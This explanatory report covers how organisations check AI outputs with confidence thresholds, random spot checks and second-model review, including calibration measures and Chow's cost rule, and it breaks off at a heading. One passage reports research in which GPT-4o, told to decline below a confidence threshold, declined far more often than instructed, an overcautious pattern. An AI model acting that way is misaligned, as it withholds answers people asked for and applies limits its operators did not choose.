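# Checking AI Outputs: Confidence Thresholds, Spot-Check Sampling and Second-Model Review

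## What a check on AI output has to achieve

Organisations now use AI systems to produce more records, answers, code and documents than any staff could read in full. Some of that output is wrong, and wrong items usually look just like right ones. An organisation therefore needs a verification design, which is a rule for which outputs get checked, who or what checks them, and what happens afterwards. Three common designs are to have people check the outputs with the lowest confidence scores, to have people check a random sample, and to have a second AI pass review the work and flag inconsistencies.

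Suppose a company's AI system extracts supplier names, dates and amounts from 10,000 invoices a week. It gets 5% of them wrong, which makes 500 wrong records, and the company's reviewers have time to check 1,000. These figures are illustrative and stay the same from here on.

### Checking everything and checking nothing

Checking every output and checking none both fail. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, illustrates the problem with bullets that the US military tested in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, while testing none risked failures in battle. Reading an invoice doesn't destroy it, but it takes up a reviewer's time, which the company bought the AI system to save.

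Checking can take a lot of time. On a set of professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, an expert needs 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a draft of it. Lijo (2026) concludes in *Counting the Bandages* that if an expert reviews every draft, the process can be at most about 3.7 times as fast as the expert working alone, even if the drafts arrive instantly and contain no errors. This estimate uses the benchmark's grading time as a stand-in for review time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that, in software, review capacity does not expand just because a fleet of coding agents can produce more patches.

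Full review is also less thorough than it sounds. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, explains why in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026). People generally know when they have finished writing a document, but checking one has no obvious stopping point because the reviewer doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it might take. Feigh compares the task to airport security, where screeners miss rare threats more often than common ones.

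In a global survey by Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. The resulting errors sometimes become public. KPMG published a report on AI agents in October 2025 and later withdrew it. According to Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had all told the Financial Times that the report described their AI use incorrectly. The errors had been in print for about eight months. Deloitte Australia apologised for errors in an A$440,000 government report. Umesh (2026), in *PwC AI reports tainted by hallucination errors*, writes that the Financial Times also found fabricated citations in reports from PwC.

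Checking nothing can still be the right policy if errors are rare enough or take little enough time to fix later. Lijo calculates the threshold using a simple model of a reviewer searching a draft. Suppose that an error, if there is one, takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, and that an undetected error takes up 600 minutes later on. Finding one then saves 590 minutes. At an error rate *q*, the first minute of checking has a chance of about *q*/5 of finding an error, so it saves more time than it takes only if *q* is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. This threshold depends heavily on how much time an undetected error takes up later. If a wrong invoice took only 30 minutes to correct later, the threshold would be 5/20, or 25%, and the company would do better to leave its 5% of errors alone. However, the company has to know its error rate to use the formula, and it can learn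 that only by checking.

### The three designs

A confidence gate accepts outputs whose confidence score is at or above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The score is a number attached to each output that should track how likely the output is to be correct. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has used a confidence gate since its 2014 survey of workplace injuries. Employers describe each case in their own words, and a model proposes standard codes for details such as the occupation, injury and body part. The agency uses the model's code if the model's confidence exceeds a predetermined threshold, according to its *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*. How well a gate works depends on whether the scores match how often outputs are actually correct (calibration) and whether they rank correct outputs above wrong ones (discrimination).

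For a spot check, the organisation draws outputs at random, with known probabilities and regardless of their confidence scores, and people check them. Some software offers this alongside a gate. AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* describes a service, closed to new customers since 30 July 2026, that sends people either low-confidence predictions or random samples. Customers can set a percentage of scanned forms to go to reviewers whatever their confidence scores.

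In a second-model check, the same model or another one redoes or reviews the output. For data extraction, UI Insight's teaching material suggests running the same extraction several times and sending the disagreements to a person. Microsoft's blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes Critique, a feature for research reports in which one model searches and drafts and a second reviews the draft before the user receives it. The second model improves the report itself, so nobody has to see what it changed. Any such check is weak against false agreement, where both models accept the same false claim and nobody is alerted. MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a chapter of a guide for researchers, therefore treats disagreement between two models as worth investigating and agreement as adding only modest confidence.

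### Three jobs under one name

"Verification" can mean catching individual errors before anyone uses the output, measuring the overall error rate, or noticing when that rate changes, as it may when a vendor updates the model or a supplier redesigns its invoices. Industrial quality control separated these jobs long ago. NIST stresses that acceptance sampling is for deciding whether a batch is acceptable, not for estimating its quality, and it treats long-run control of the process separately.

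A design that does one job well can be useless for another. Suppose the invoice company's reviewers spend the week checking a random sample of 1,000 invoices. They will find about 50 errors, which lets the company estimate its error rate quite closely, but the other 450 or so wrong records go into the accounts. If the reviewers instead check the 1,000 invoices with the lowest confidence scores and find 300 errors, they catch six times as many. But the company can't use that count to estimate how many errors remain among the 9,000 higher-scoring invoices that nobody checked. In this example, 200 remain, which is known only because the example sets the total at 500.

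To notice change, someone has to repeat a measurement in the same way each time. The number of flags from a second-model check isn't enough by itself, because if it halves, the first model may be making fewer errors or the second may be missing more of them.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' model assigned about 85% of all codes for 2019. For 2020, the agency sent every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to human coders because such cases were new and numerous. After it added Covid cases to the training data, the model's share rose to about 92% for 2021–22. It fell to 81% for 2023, when a new classification system came in and the old training data did not convert cleanly. The agency knew about both changes and could act on them, but a redesigned invoice may come without warning. A 2019 presentation by the bureau recommends holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing to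 deal with unexpected changes.

The jobs depend on one another. Lijo had an AI reviewer check financial briefs written by another model, after planting a wrong figure in 30% of the drafts. The reviewer could look up any figure in the company filings, at a stated cost per lookup. When its instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment covers one AI model and isn't direct evidence about people, but it shows how a bad measurement of the error rate can lead a reviewer to skip a check that works when applied.

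### Counting errors

Five terms are useful for comparing designs. An *escaped error* is a wrong output that passes every check and that somebody then uses. A *false alarm* is a correct output that a check flags as wrong or doubtful. A check's *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it flags. *Coverage* is the share of outputs that a gate accepts without review. If people can review only 1,000 of 10,000 invoices, coverage must be at least 90%. *Review time* is the time people spend on the outputs sent to them, including false alarms.

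That list omits accuracy, the figure that vendors like to quote, because it hides most of what matters. A check is 95% accurate if it gives the right verdict on 95% of outputs. All of the checks below are 95% accurate on the 10,000 invoices, of which 500 are wrong. The table assumes that reviewers correct every wrong record they see.

| Invoices flagged | Wrong records caught | False alarms | Escaped errors | Detection rate | Accuracy |
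|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0% | 95% |
| 400 | 200 | 200 | 300 | 40% | 95% |
| 950 | 475 | 475 | 25 | 95% | 95% |

A check that flags nothing is 95% accurate because it correctly passes all 9,500 correct invoices. The check that flags 400 invoices appears to work but misses most of the errors. Accuracy is even less informative when errors are rarer. If only 1% of the invoices were wrong, flagging nothing would be 99% accurate, and a check with the bottom row's 95% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate would flag 95 wrong invoices and 495 correct ones, or about five false alarms for every real error.

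A clean result is also weaker evidence when errors are rare. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, study a reviewer who checks a few claims in a long document and passes it if they are all true. They assume that half of all documents are sound and that each unsound one contains two false claims. With five claims checked, an unsound document of 10 claims passes 22% of the time, and one of 80 claims passes 88% of the time. A 10-claim document that passes is therefore 82% likely to be sound, but an 80-claim document that passes is only 53% likely to be, compared with 50% before the check. Raising that 53% to at least 80% would take 40 checks. The study assumes the reviewer never misjudges a claim, so real checks will do worse.

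A stricter check usually catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, so a sensible way to compare checks is to fix one rate and measure the other. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) does this for AI-written solutions to hard mathematics problems, where experts must read whatever the automatic check doesn't reject. It limits the rejection of valid solutions to 5% and measures how many invalid ones the check removes. At that limit, the paper's method left experts with 52% fewer invalid solutions than a vote among AI verdicts did on one set of problems, and 34% fewer on another.

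### Decisive tests and judgement

Simple tests can catch some errors without confidence thresholds, spot checks or a second model. A computer can test whether the line items and tax on each of the 10,000 invoices add up to the total, whether code compiles, and whether a cited source exists. It can also check each record against a schema, a formal description of the fields a record must have, to catch a missing date or a word where a number should be.

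People often skip these tests. Sherman (2026), in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*, recounts how GPTZero, an AI-detection company, analysed the KPMG report and its 45 citations after publication. KPMG could have looked up the citations itself before October 2025, in perhaps an afternoon. A general human review does not replace these tests. Hom (2026), in *AI Output*, notes that human review had not caught the invented sources that accounting firms published.

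A decisive test settles only what it covers. MIDAS separates citations to papers that don't exist from citations to real papers that don't contain the claim, and only reading the paper will expose the second kind. An invoice's figures can add up even if the supplier's name is wrong. Experts also sometimes disagree on the right answer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that two experts coding the same injury descriptions agreed about 70% of the time. When experts disagree, the error rate depends partly on whose judgement the organisation treats as correct.

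It helps to run the decisive tests first and reserve human review for what they can't settle. Fahn and Li, of the University of Hong Kong, observe that line-by-line review of AI-written code no longer scales, and that good teams have moved verification into specifications and tests. They treat work that nobody can formally specify as a separate problem. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes a similar order for science, in which automated checks form the bottom layer, people review random samples and flagged items above that, and high-stakes claims get full review.

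In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when a limited number of reviews has to cover both sorts of error. They built 720 answers from financial tables and scientific claims, made half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. Ranking the answers by how likely they seemed to be wrong left 88% of the wrong ones uncorrected. A ranking that also weighed how serious and how fixable each error was reduced this to 72%, but it did so by directing reviewers to errors with an obvious repair. Reviewers saw all but 7% of the altered numbers and none of the answers that overstated the scope of the evidence. A program could have caught an altered number that contradicts its own source table.

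So the three designs matter mainly for outputs that need judgement. The invoice company has already run its arithmetic and format tests on every record, and the 500 wrong records passed them. Their errors are ones such as a plausible date taken from the wrong line of the page, or a payment recorded against the wrong branch of the right supplier.

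## Confidence scores and what they measure

To run a confidence gate, the invoice company needs a score for every record, but a language model doesn't supply one ready-made. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that no number it computes is the probability that the whole answer is correct. Someone has to build a score from the probabilities of the individual tokens, the model's own statement of how sure it is, the agreement among several answers to the same question, or the output of a classifier trained on graded examples.

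### How to obtain a score

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose it copies a date from an invoice in three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.98. Multiplying them gives 0.58, the probability of producing exactly that string. Products shrink as answers get longer, so a common score is the geometric mean of the *N* token probabilities, which here is about 0.83:

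score = exp[(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(token, given the prompt and all earlier tokens)]

This score takes almost no extra computation, but it requires the token probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers of proprietary models often restrict access to them. Alves and Vermeersch found the score much more useful when they averaged over the answer itself than over the whole output, about four-fifths of which was formatting and a longer explanation. The score measures how likely the wording is, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be right. For example, "14 March" and "March 14" are the same date, but the model splits its probability between them, so each scores lower.

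Stated confidence is easier to get because you only have to ask the model for it. In ConfidenceBench, a model answers a multiple-choice question and gives a probability from 0 to 100 in the same reply. You can also show the model its finished answer in a separate call and ask how likely that answer is to be correct. Both methods work with any model that returns text. The first adds a few tokens, and the second adds one call.

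To measure agreement, the company could run the same extraction ten times, with some randomness in how the model picks tokens, and use the share of runs that return the most common value. That works for dates and amounts, but free-text answers are rarely worded the same way twice. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares meanings instead of wordings. The method samples several answers and uses another model to check whether two answers imply each other. If they do, they go in the same group. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the groups, and a high value is a sign of uncertainty. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, ten that split into groups of seven, two and one have an entropy of 0.80, and ten with different meanings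 have an entropy of 2.30.

Semantic entropy works with closed models, but it requires multiple samples per prompt, usually 5 to 20 according to *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026). *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the model that compares the samples' meanings requires further computation. At ten samples per invoice, the company's 10,000 weekly invoices would require 100,000 extractions.

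The last approach is to train a classifier to predict whether an answer is correct. This requires outputs that someone has already graded. If the company runs an open model on its own computers, the classifier can use the model's internal state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its next token. Alves and Vermeersch do this with a "confidence score head" that takes 2,304 such numbers at the last token of the answer and turns them into a probability by logistic regression. The head has 2,305 parameters, and fitting it took under two minutes once they had collected the internal states. For closed models, they train classifiers on only the text of the source passage, the question and the answer.

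| Score | Access needed | Extra cost per output |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens or one call |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | Text | Typically 5 to 20 answers instead of one, plus a model to compare meanings in free text |
| Classifier on internal states | Open model and graded outputs | Almost none after training |
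| Classifier on text | Text and graded outputs | One pass of a small text model |

Confidence scores that take more computation aren't always better. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compared how well several scores predicted which mathematics problems a 4-billion-parameter model could solve. The measure was macro F1, which averages performance on solvable and unsolvable problems and has a maximum of 1. Agreement among five answers scored 0.78, the lowest token probability in a single answer 0.76, and semantic entropy 0.75. Training the model to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a problem or hand it over did best at 0.80, but merely prompting it to decide did not work reliably.

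### When a model repeats its mistakes

Agreement between runs is evidence of correctness only if wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Farquhar and colleagues aim their method at confabulations, their term for errors that are arbitrary and so vary from run to run. If the model mistakes the delivery date for the invoice date every time, ten runs will agree and the record will get the highest possible score.

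Such errors are common enough to matter. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports repeated runs of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. In 28% of the distinct cases, everyone who ran the test got a confident wrong answer. Some of these errors may reflect faulty answer keys or the model's preference for certain answer positions. Detectors based on agreement do worse than chance on errors that a model repeats consistently, according to earlier work by Tan and colleagues cited in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026).

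Reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, seem to make this worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode on and off while keeping the rest of each model fixed, and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. In at least one model, a higher token probability went with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. A company that switches on a reasoning mode should therefore test its confidence score again.

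### Calibration and discrimination

A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *s*, a fraction *s* of the outputs with that score are correct. With a limited number of outputs, nobody can test this at every value, so researchers sort the outputs into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width. Let bin *k* hold *n*ₖ of the *N* outputs, with a mean score of *s*ₖ and a share *a*ₖ of correct outputs. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the size of the bins:

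ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*s*ₖ − *a*ₖ|

An ECE of 0.10 means that scores are off by ten percentage points on average. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct outputs above wrong ones. Its usual measure, ROC-AUC (also written AUROC), is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots the share of correct outputs accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted at every possible threshold.

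The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is an output's confidence score and *y* is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*s*ₖ − *a*ₖ)². It is the calibration error again, squared, so despite its name a low value is good.
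- Resolution is Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*a*ₖ − *a*)², where *a* is the share of all outputs that are correct. It is high when some bins contain many more errors than others.
- Uncertainty is *a*(1 − *a*). It depends only on how often the model is right, so no confidence score can change it.

With bins, the split is exact if all outputs in a bin have the same score, and otherwise approximate.

Suppose the invoice company gives every record a score of 0.95. This score is perfectly calibrated, since 95% of the records are correct, but it is useless for a gate, which can only accept all the records or none. The table compares it with two scores that pick out the same 1,000 doubtful invoices as in the earlier example. Of those invoices, 300 are wrong, and the other 9,000 contain 200 errors.

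| Score | ECE | ROC-AUC | Brier score | Errors found in 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for every invoice | 0 | 0.50 | 0.048 | about 50 |
| 0.70 for the doubtful 1,000, 0.978 for the rest | 0 | 0.76 | 0.041 | 300 |
| 0.20 for the doubtful 1,000, 0.60 for the rest | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.194 | 300 |

The constant score has the best possible ECE and a far better Brier score than the badly calibrated score in the bottom row. But reviewers can use the bottom row's score to choose which invoices to read, and they can't use the constant score for this because it is the same for every invoice.

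Real confidence scores can behave much like the constant score. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested whether a rescaled token probability could predict if small coding models would complete their tasks. For one model working on Python tasks, the score had a nearly perfect ECE of 0.002 but a ROC-AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance.

### What rescaling can repair

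The bottom row of the table is easy to fix. Anyone with enough graded invoices can see that 0.20 should be 0.70 and that 0.60 should be 0.978. Platt scaling does the same for a score with many values. It fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to graded outputs, and replaces each score *p* with a new one:

new score = σ(*a* × log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

As long as *a* is positive, rescaling keeps the outputs in the same order, so every threshold on the old score has an equivalent on the new score that accepts exactly the same outputs. Rescaling can make the scores match how often outputs are correct, but it doesn't change the ROC-AUC or the share of outputs that a gate can accept at a given accuracy.

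*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every answer has the same confidence score, 80% of the answers are correct, and the other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. Lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.10 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. The wrong answers still have the same score as the correct ones, although a check of the units would catch every error. Ranking correct answers above wrong ones more reliably requires information beyond the existing score, such as the model's internal state or the text of the answer.

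### Eight scores on the same answers

Alves and Vermeersch ran the most direct comparison of these scores for use in a gate. They had Gemma 2, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters, answer 10,705 questions they had kept out of the training data. Of these, 10,541 came from SQuAD, in which the answer is a phrase in a supplied passage, and 164 came from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. An automatic grader compared each answer with reference answers and marked 81% as correct.

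They then computed eight scores for the answers: the head that reads the internal state, three classifiers that read only text, the token probability, the model's stated confidence, the same model's judgement of its answer in a separate call, and a probability from Laya, a small model designed to output decisions instead of text. For each score, they found the threshold at which the accepted answers were 95% correct and measured the gate's coverage. The table shows the best of the three text classifiers. The last column gives the same measure for six datasets they had not used in training.

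| Score | ECE | ROC-AUC | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% accuracy | Coverage at 95%, unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head on internal state | 0.22 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Text classifier (random forest) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Model judging its own answer | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
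| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two scores with the lowest ECE, stated confidence and the model's judgement of its own answers, are the worst for a gate. Across the 10,705 answers, stated confidence took only 8 different values and the model's judgements took 13. With each score, most answers shared a single value close to the overall accuracy, so both scores behaved much like the constant score in the invoice example. The trained head's ECE was about three times as high because its scores were too low, but it ranked answers well enough for the gate to accept most of them.

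ROC-AUC is a better guide than ECE, but it understates the differences between confidence scores. At 95% accuracy, the head accepts four times as many answers as token probability, although its ROC-AUC is only 0.08 higher (0.88 versus 0.80). ROC-AUC averages over all thresholds, while a high accuracy target depends on the answers with the highest scores. Even a few errors among those can push the threshold so high that few answers pass it.

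The head also made better use of reviewers' time. At the 95% target, 43% of the answers it sent to a person were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, and the errors it let through made up about 3% of all answers. With the random-forest classifier, only 24% of the answers sent for review were wrong.

Rescaling had the effect that the theory predicts. Before rescaling, the head had a Brier score of 0.16, the same as a constant score equal to the model's accuracy. Platt scaling cut the head's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and its Brier score to 0.09, while its ROC-AUC stayed at 0.88. After Platt scaling, every score had an ECE of 0.02 or less, but the Brier score for stated confidence was still 0.15.

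Performance fell further on new material. On the six unseen datasets, which included biomedical questions, film plots and school textbooks, Gemma 2 answered 65% of 8,724 questions correctly. The head still ranked these answers fairly well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.83, but answers that scored at least 0.5 were only 88% correct, down from 95% on the original data. The coverage of 20.7% is a best case, because the researchers chose a fresh threshold using the correct answers from the new datasets. They can't tell how much of the drop came from the model making more errors and how much from a shift in the scores. Results also varied widely between datasets. At the 0.5 threshold, the head accepted 94% of the correct answers in one dataset and 21% of those in another. If the invoice company fits a head on its current suppliers' invoices, it should expect the scores to remain useful for ranking answers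 when new suppliers arrive, but answers above the threshold to be less accurate than intended.

The study's main limit is that it used Gemma 2, which is tiny by current standards. Both the stated confidence and the self-judgements came from this model, so their failure is weak evidence about how well a frontier model can assess itself. Nearly all the questions were also of one kind, and the results on the 164 TruthfulQA questions were too uncertain to show which score was better. The study left out agreement among repeated answers because of its cost. Both researchers work for Egen AI, a consulting company that funded the study, and their code isn't public.

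Some evidence from other models and tasks also favors internal states. Mammen and colleagues compared confidence scores for three open coding models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on three kinds of multi-step task. In all nine combinations of model and task, a classifier on internal states was the best at ranking successes above failures. The best such classifier in each combination had a ROC-AUC between 0.70 and 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for token probability. These models are small too, and users of closed frontier models can't read the internal states. For them, stated confidence is often the only score that comes with a single answer.

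### Stated confidence in frontier models

Larger models do better than Gemma 2, but not reliably. ConfidenceBench tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that only a person who had been in a particular place at a particular time could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models, had the worst score, 0.367. Larger models generally beat smaller ones from the same family.

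A single model's calibration can also vary by task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident at telling real portraits from generated ones, by up to 29 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was off by only 0.1 points. But the same model was overconfident on questions about financial documents in Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026). When it had only the relevant documents to read, its average stated confidence was 98.5, but only 82.9% of its 123 answers were correct. It stated a confidence of 90 or more for every answer, so a gate with a threshold of 90 would have accepted all 21 wrong ones.

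Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a more useful spread of confidence scores on the same questions. It gave 97 answers a score of 90 or more, and 95% of those were correct. The same gate would have sent the other 26 answers, about a fifth of the total, to a person and caught 8 of the 13 errors. The sample was small, with 41 questions each asked three times. Sánchez also found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers as wrong, which makes both models look more overconfident than they were.

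The wording of a prompt affects how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used models to judge whether a text was faithful to its source. Revised prompts, including one that explained each level of a confidence scale, improved calibration for every model tested.

The largest gaps between stated confidence and actual success appear when a model has to predict or assess its success at a long task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average stated chance of success was 62%, but it solved only 9, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating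 50% every time. Its forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.71. The 17 problems it rated at 75% or more included 4 of the 9 it solved, a success rate more than three times as high as on the rest. With only nine successes, these measures of ranking are rough estimates. The model also made its forecasts before starting work, so they aren't quite the same as confidence scores on finished outputs.

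In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 substantial software tasks. Another agent running on the same model then reviewed each finished patch and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
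| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Here the ranking was nearly worthless as well. The agents ranked the tasks slightly better when they made their estimates before any code was written, perhaps because a plausible-looking patch is reassuring, but the differences were within the margin of error. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the ECE for GPT-5.2 Codex from 0.42 to 0.30. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.01. But with a ROC-AUC of 0.58, using the rescaled score is not far from assigning every patch the same 35%. A manager could use it to forecast how many of 100 patches will fail, but it would be little help in choosing which ones to read.

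All of these models now have successors, and the portrait study shows how much can change from one month's models to the next. Even so, the results show that calibration on one task isn't evidence of calibration on another. The invoice company would have to grade a few hundred of its own records and use them to measure both calibration and ranking.

### Whether models use their own confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found evidence that a model's stated confidence is connected to other things the model does, and is not just a number produced because someone asked for one. They first gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the rescaled token probability of each answer and the model's stated confidence in it. Then they asked the same questions again, with an extra option to decline.

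OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, mostly those on which its token probability had been low the first time. Token probability predicted its choices far better than the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily one could look up the answer. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%. In all four models that the researchers analysed, stated confidence also helped to predict when a model would decline, beyond what token probability predicted alone, even though stated confidence was the worse guide to whether the answer was correct.

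To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed the internal state of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, while it was choosing between answering and declining. They subtracted its average internal state on low-confidence questions from its average on high-confidence ones, then added or subtracted the difference as the model processed new questions. The model declined 66.5% of the questions when they pushed its state towards low confidence and 7.0% when they pushed it towards high confidence. Most of the effect came from shifting confidence between the answers and the option to decline, and much less from changing how much confidence the model required before answering.

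These models have an internal signal that works like confidence and affects what they do, but it isn't necessarily accurate. In Gemma 3, the internal state just before the answer predicted correctness with a ROC-AUC of only 0.59. When GPT-4o could decline to answer, it left more than half of the questions unanswered, yet the accuracy of the answers it gave rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

The models also didn't follow instructions about confidence exactly. When the researchers told GPT-4o to decline if its confidence was below a given threshold, it was more cautious than they had asked. With the threshold set at only 46%, it still declined about half the time when its measured confidence was 80%. Other models weighed their confidence against the threshold differently. If the invoice company told its model to leave a field blank when in doubt, the model would apply a threshold that the company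 hadn't chosen and couldn't see. If the company instead records a score for each field and applies the threshold in its own software, it can at least check what the threshold does.

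## Setting a threshold and what it guarantees

Once the invoice company has a confidence score for every record, it has to choose a threshold for its gate. Basing the threshold on the cost of a review and the cost of a mistake, or on a required error rate, is better than picking a round number such as 0.9, which is what many organisations do.

### Weighing a review against a mistake

Suppose that reviewers correct every error they see. Let a wrong output that gets through cost 1 and a review cost *c*, in the same units. If an output has probability *p* of being correct, accepting it costs 1 − *p* on average, and reviewing it costs *c* either way. Accepting is cheaper when 1 − *p* is less than *c*, which gives the rule:

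accept if *p* ≥ 1 − *c*

This is Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on classifiers that may decline to answer. When *p* is exactly 1 − *c*, both choices have the same expected loss, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes, so either is acceptable.

If a review takes 6 minutes and a wrong record takes an hour to correct later, *c* is 6/60, or 0.1, and the threshold is 0.9. Accepting a record with a 0.95 chance of being correct adds an average of 3 minutes of later correction, half the time a review takes. At 0.70, the average is 18 minutes, three times as long as a review. In the earlier example, 1,000 doubtful invoices scored 0.70 and the other 9,000 scored 0.978, so the rule sends exactly the doubtful ones to a person. Those reviews take 100 hours, and correcting the 200 errors in the accepted invoices takes another 200, for a total of 300 hours. Accepting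 everything would take 500 hours, and reviewing everything would take 1,000.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a review cost that can differ from case to case. A ten-page invoice that takes 18 minutes to review has a *c* of 0.3, so the company should set the confidence threshold for accepting it at 0.7.

Chow's rule depends on calibration, unlike a decision to review the 1,000 lowest scores. The badly calibrated score in the earlier example never rises above 0.60, so with a threshold of 0.9 the company would send all 10,000 invoices to a person. The scores don't have to be exact, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if *c* is 0.2, it doesn't matter whether a probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96, since either is enough to accept.

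Dey and colleagues show that miscalibration can make the rule worse than reviewing everything. They applied it to 598 answers to mathematics problems from a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, which got 73% of them right. With *c* at 0.10, the model's original score accepted 58% of the answers, and about 18% of those were wrong. The average cost per answer was 0.147, compared with 0.10 for reviewing everything. None of the ten scores they tried beat reviewing everything at that value of *c*. A gate saves little when the review cost is low and the model is often wrong. With *c* at 0.25, the best score accepted 85% of the answers at an average cost of 0.19, about a quarter less than reviewing everything.

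A tiny change in scores can also greatly change how many answers the rule accepts. In another of their tests on mathematics problems, again with *c* at 0.10, recalibration lowered a Qwen model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, just below the threshold of 0.9. The share of answers accepted fell from 73.0% to zero. Before recalibration, then, nearly three-quarters of all the answers had scored between 0.9 and 0.900015. If those scores were accurate, the change made almost no difference to the expected cost, because accepting and reviewing cost the same at the threshold. But the reviewers' workload went from 27% of the answers to all of them. Before a company switches on a gate, it should check how many outputs score very close to the threshold.

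Chow's rule also doesn't account for how many reviewers there are. If 3,000 invoices a week fell below 0.9, the company could still check only 1,000. It would do best to check the 1,000 with the lowest scores, which is equivalent to setting the threshold as if each review cost more.

### The risk-coverage curve

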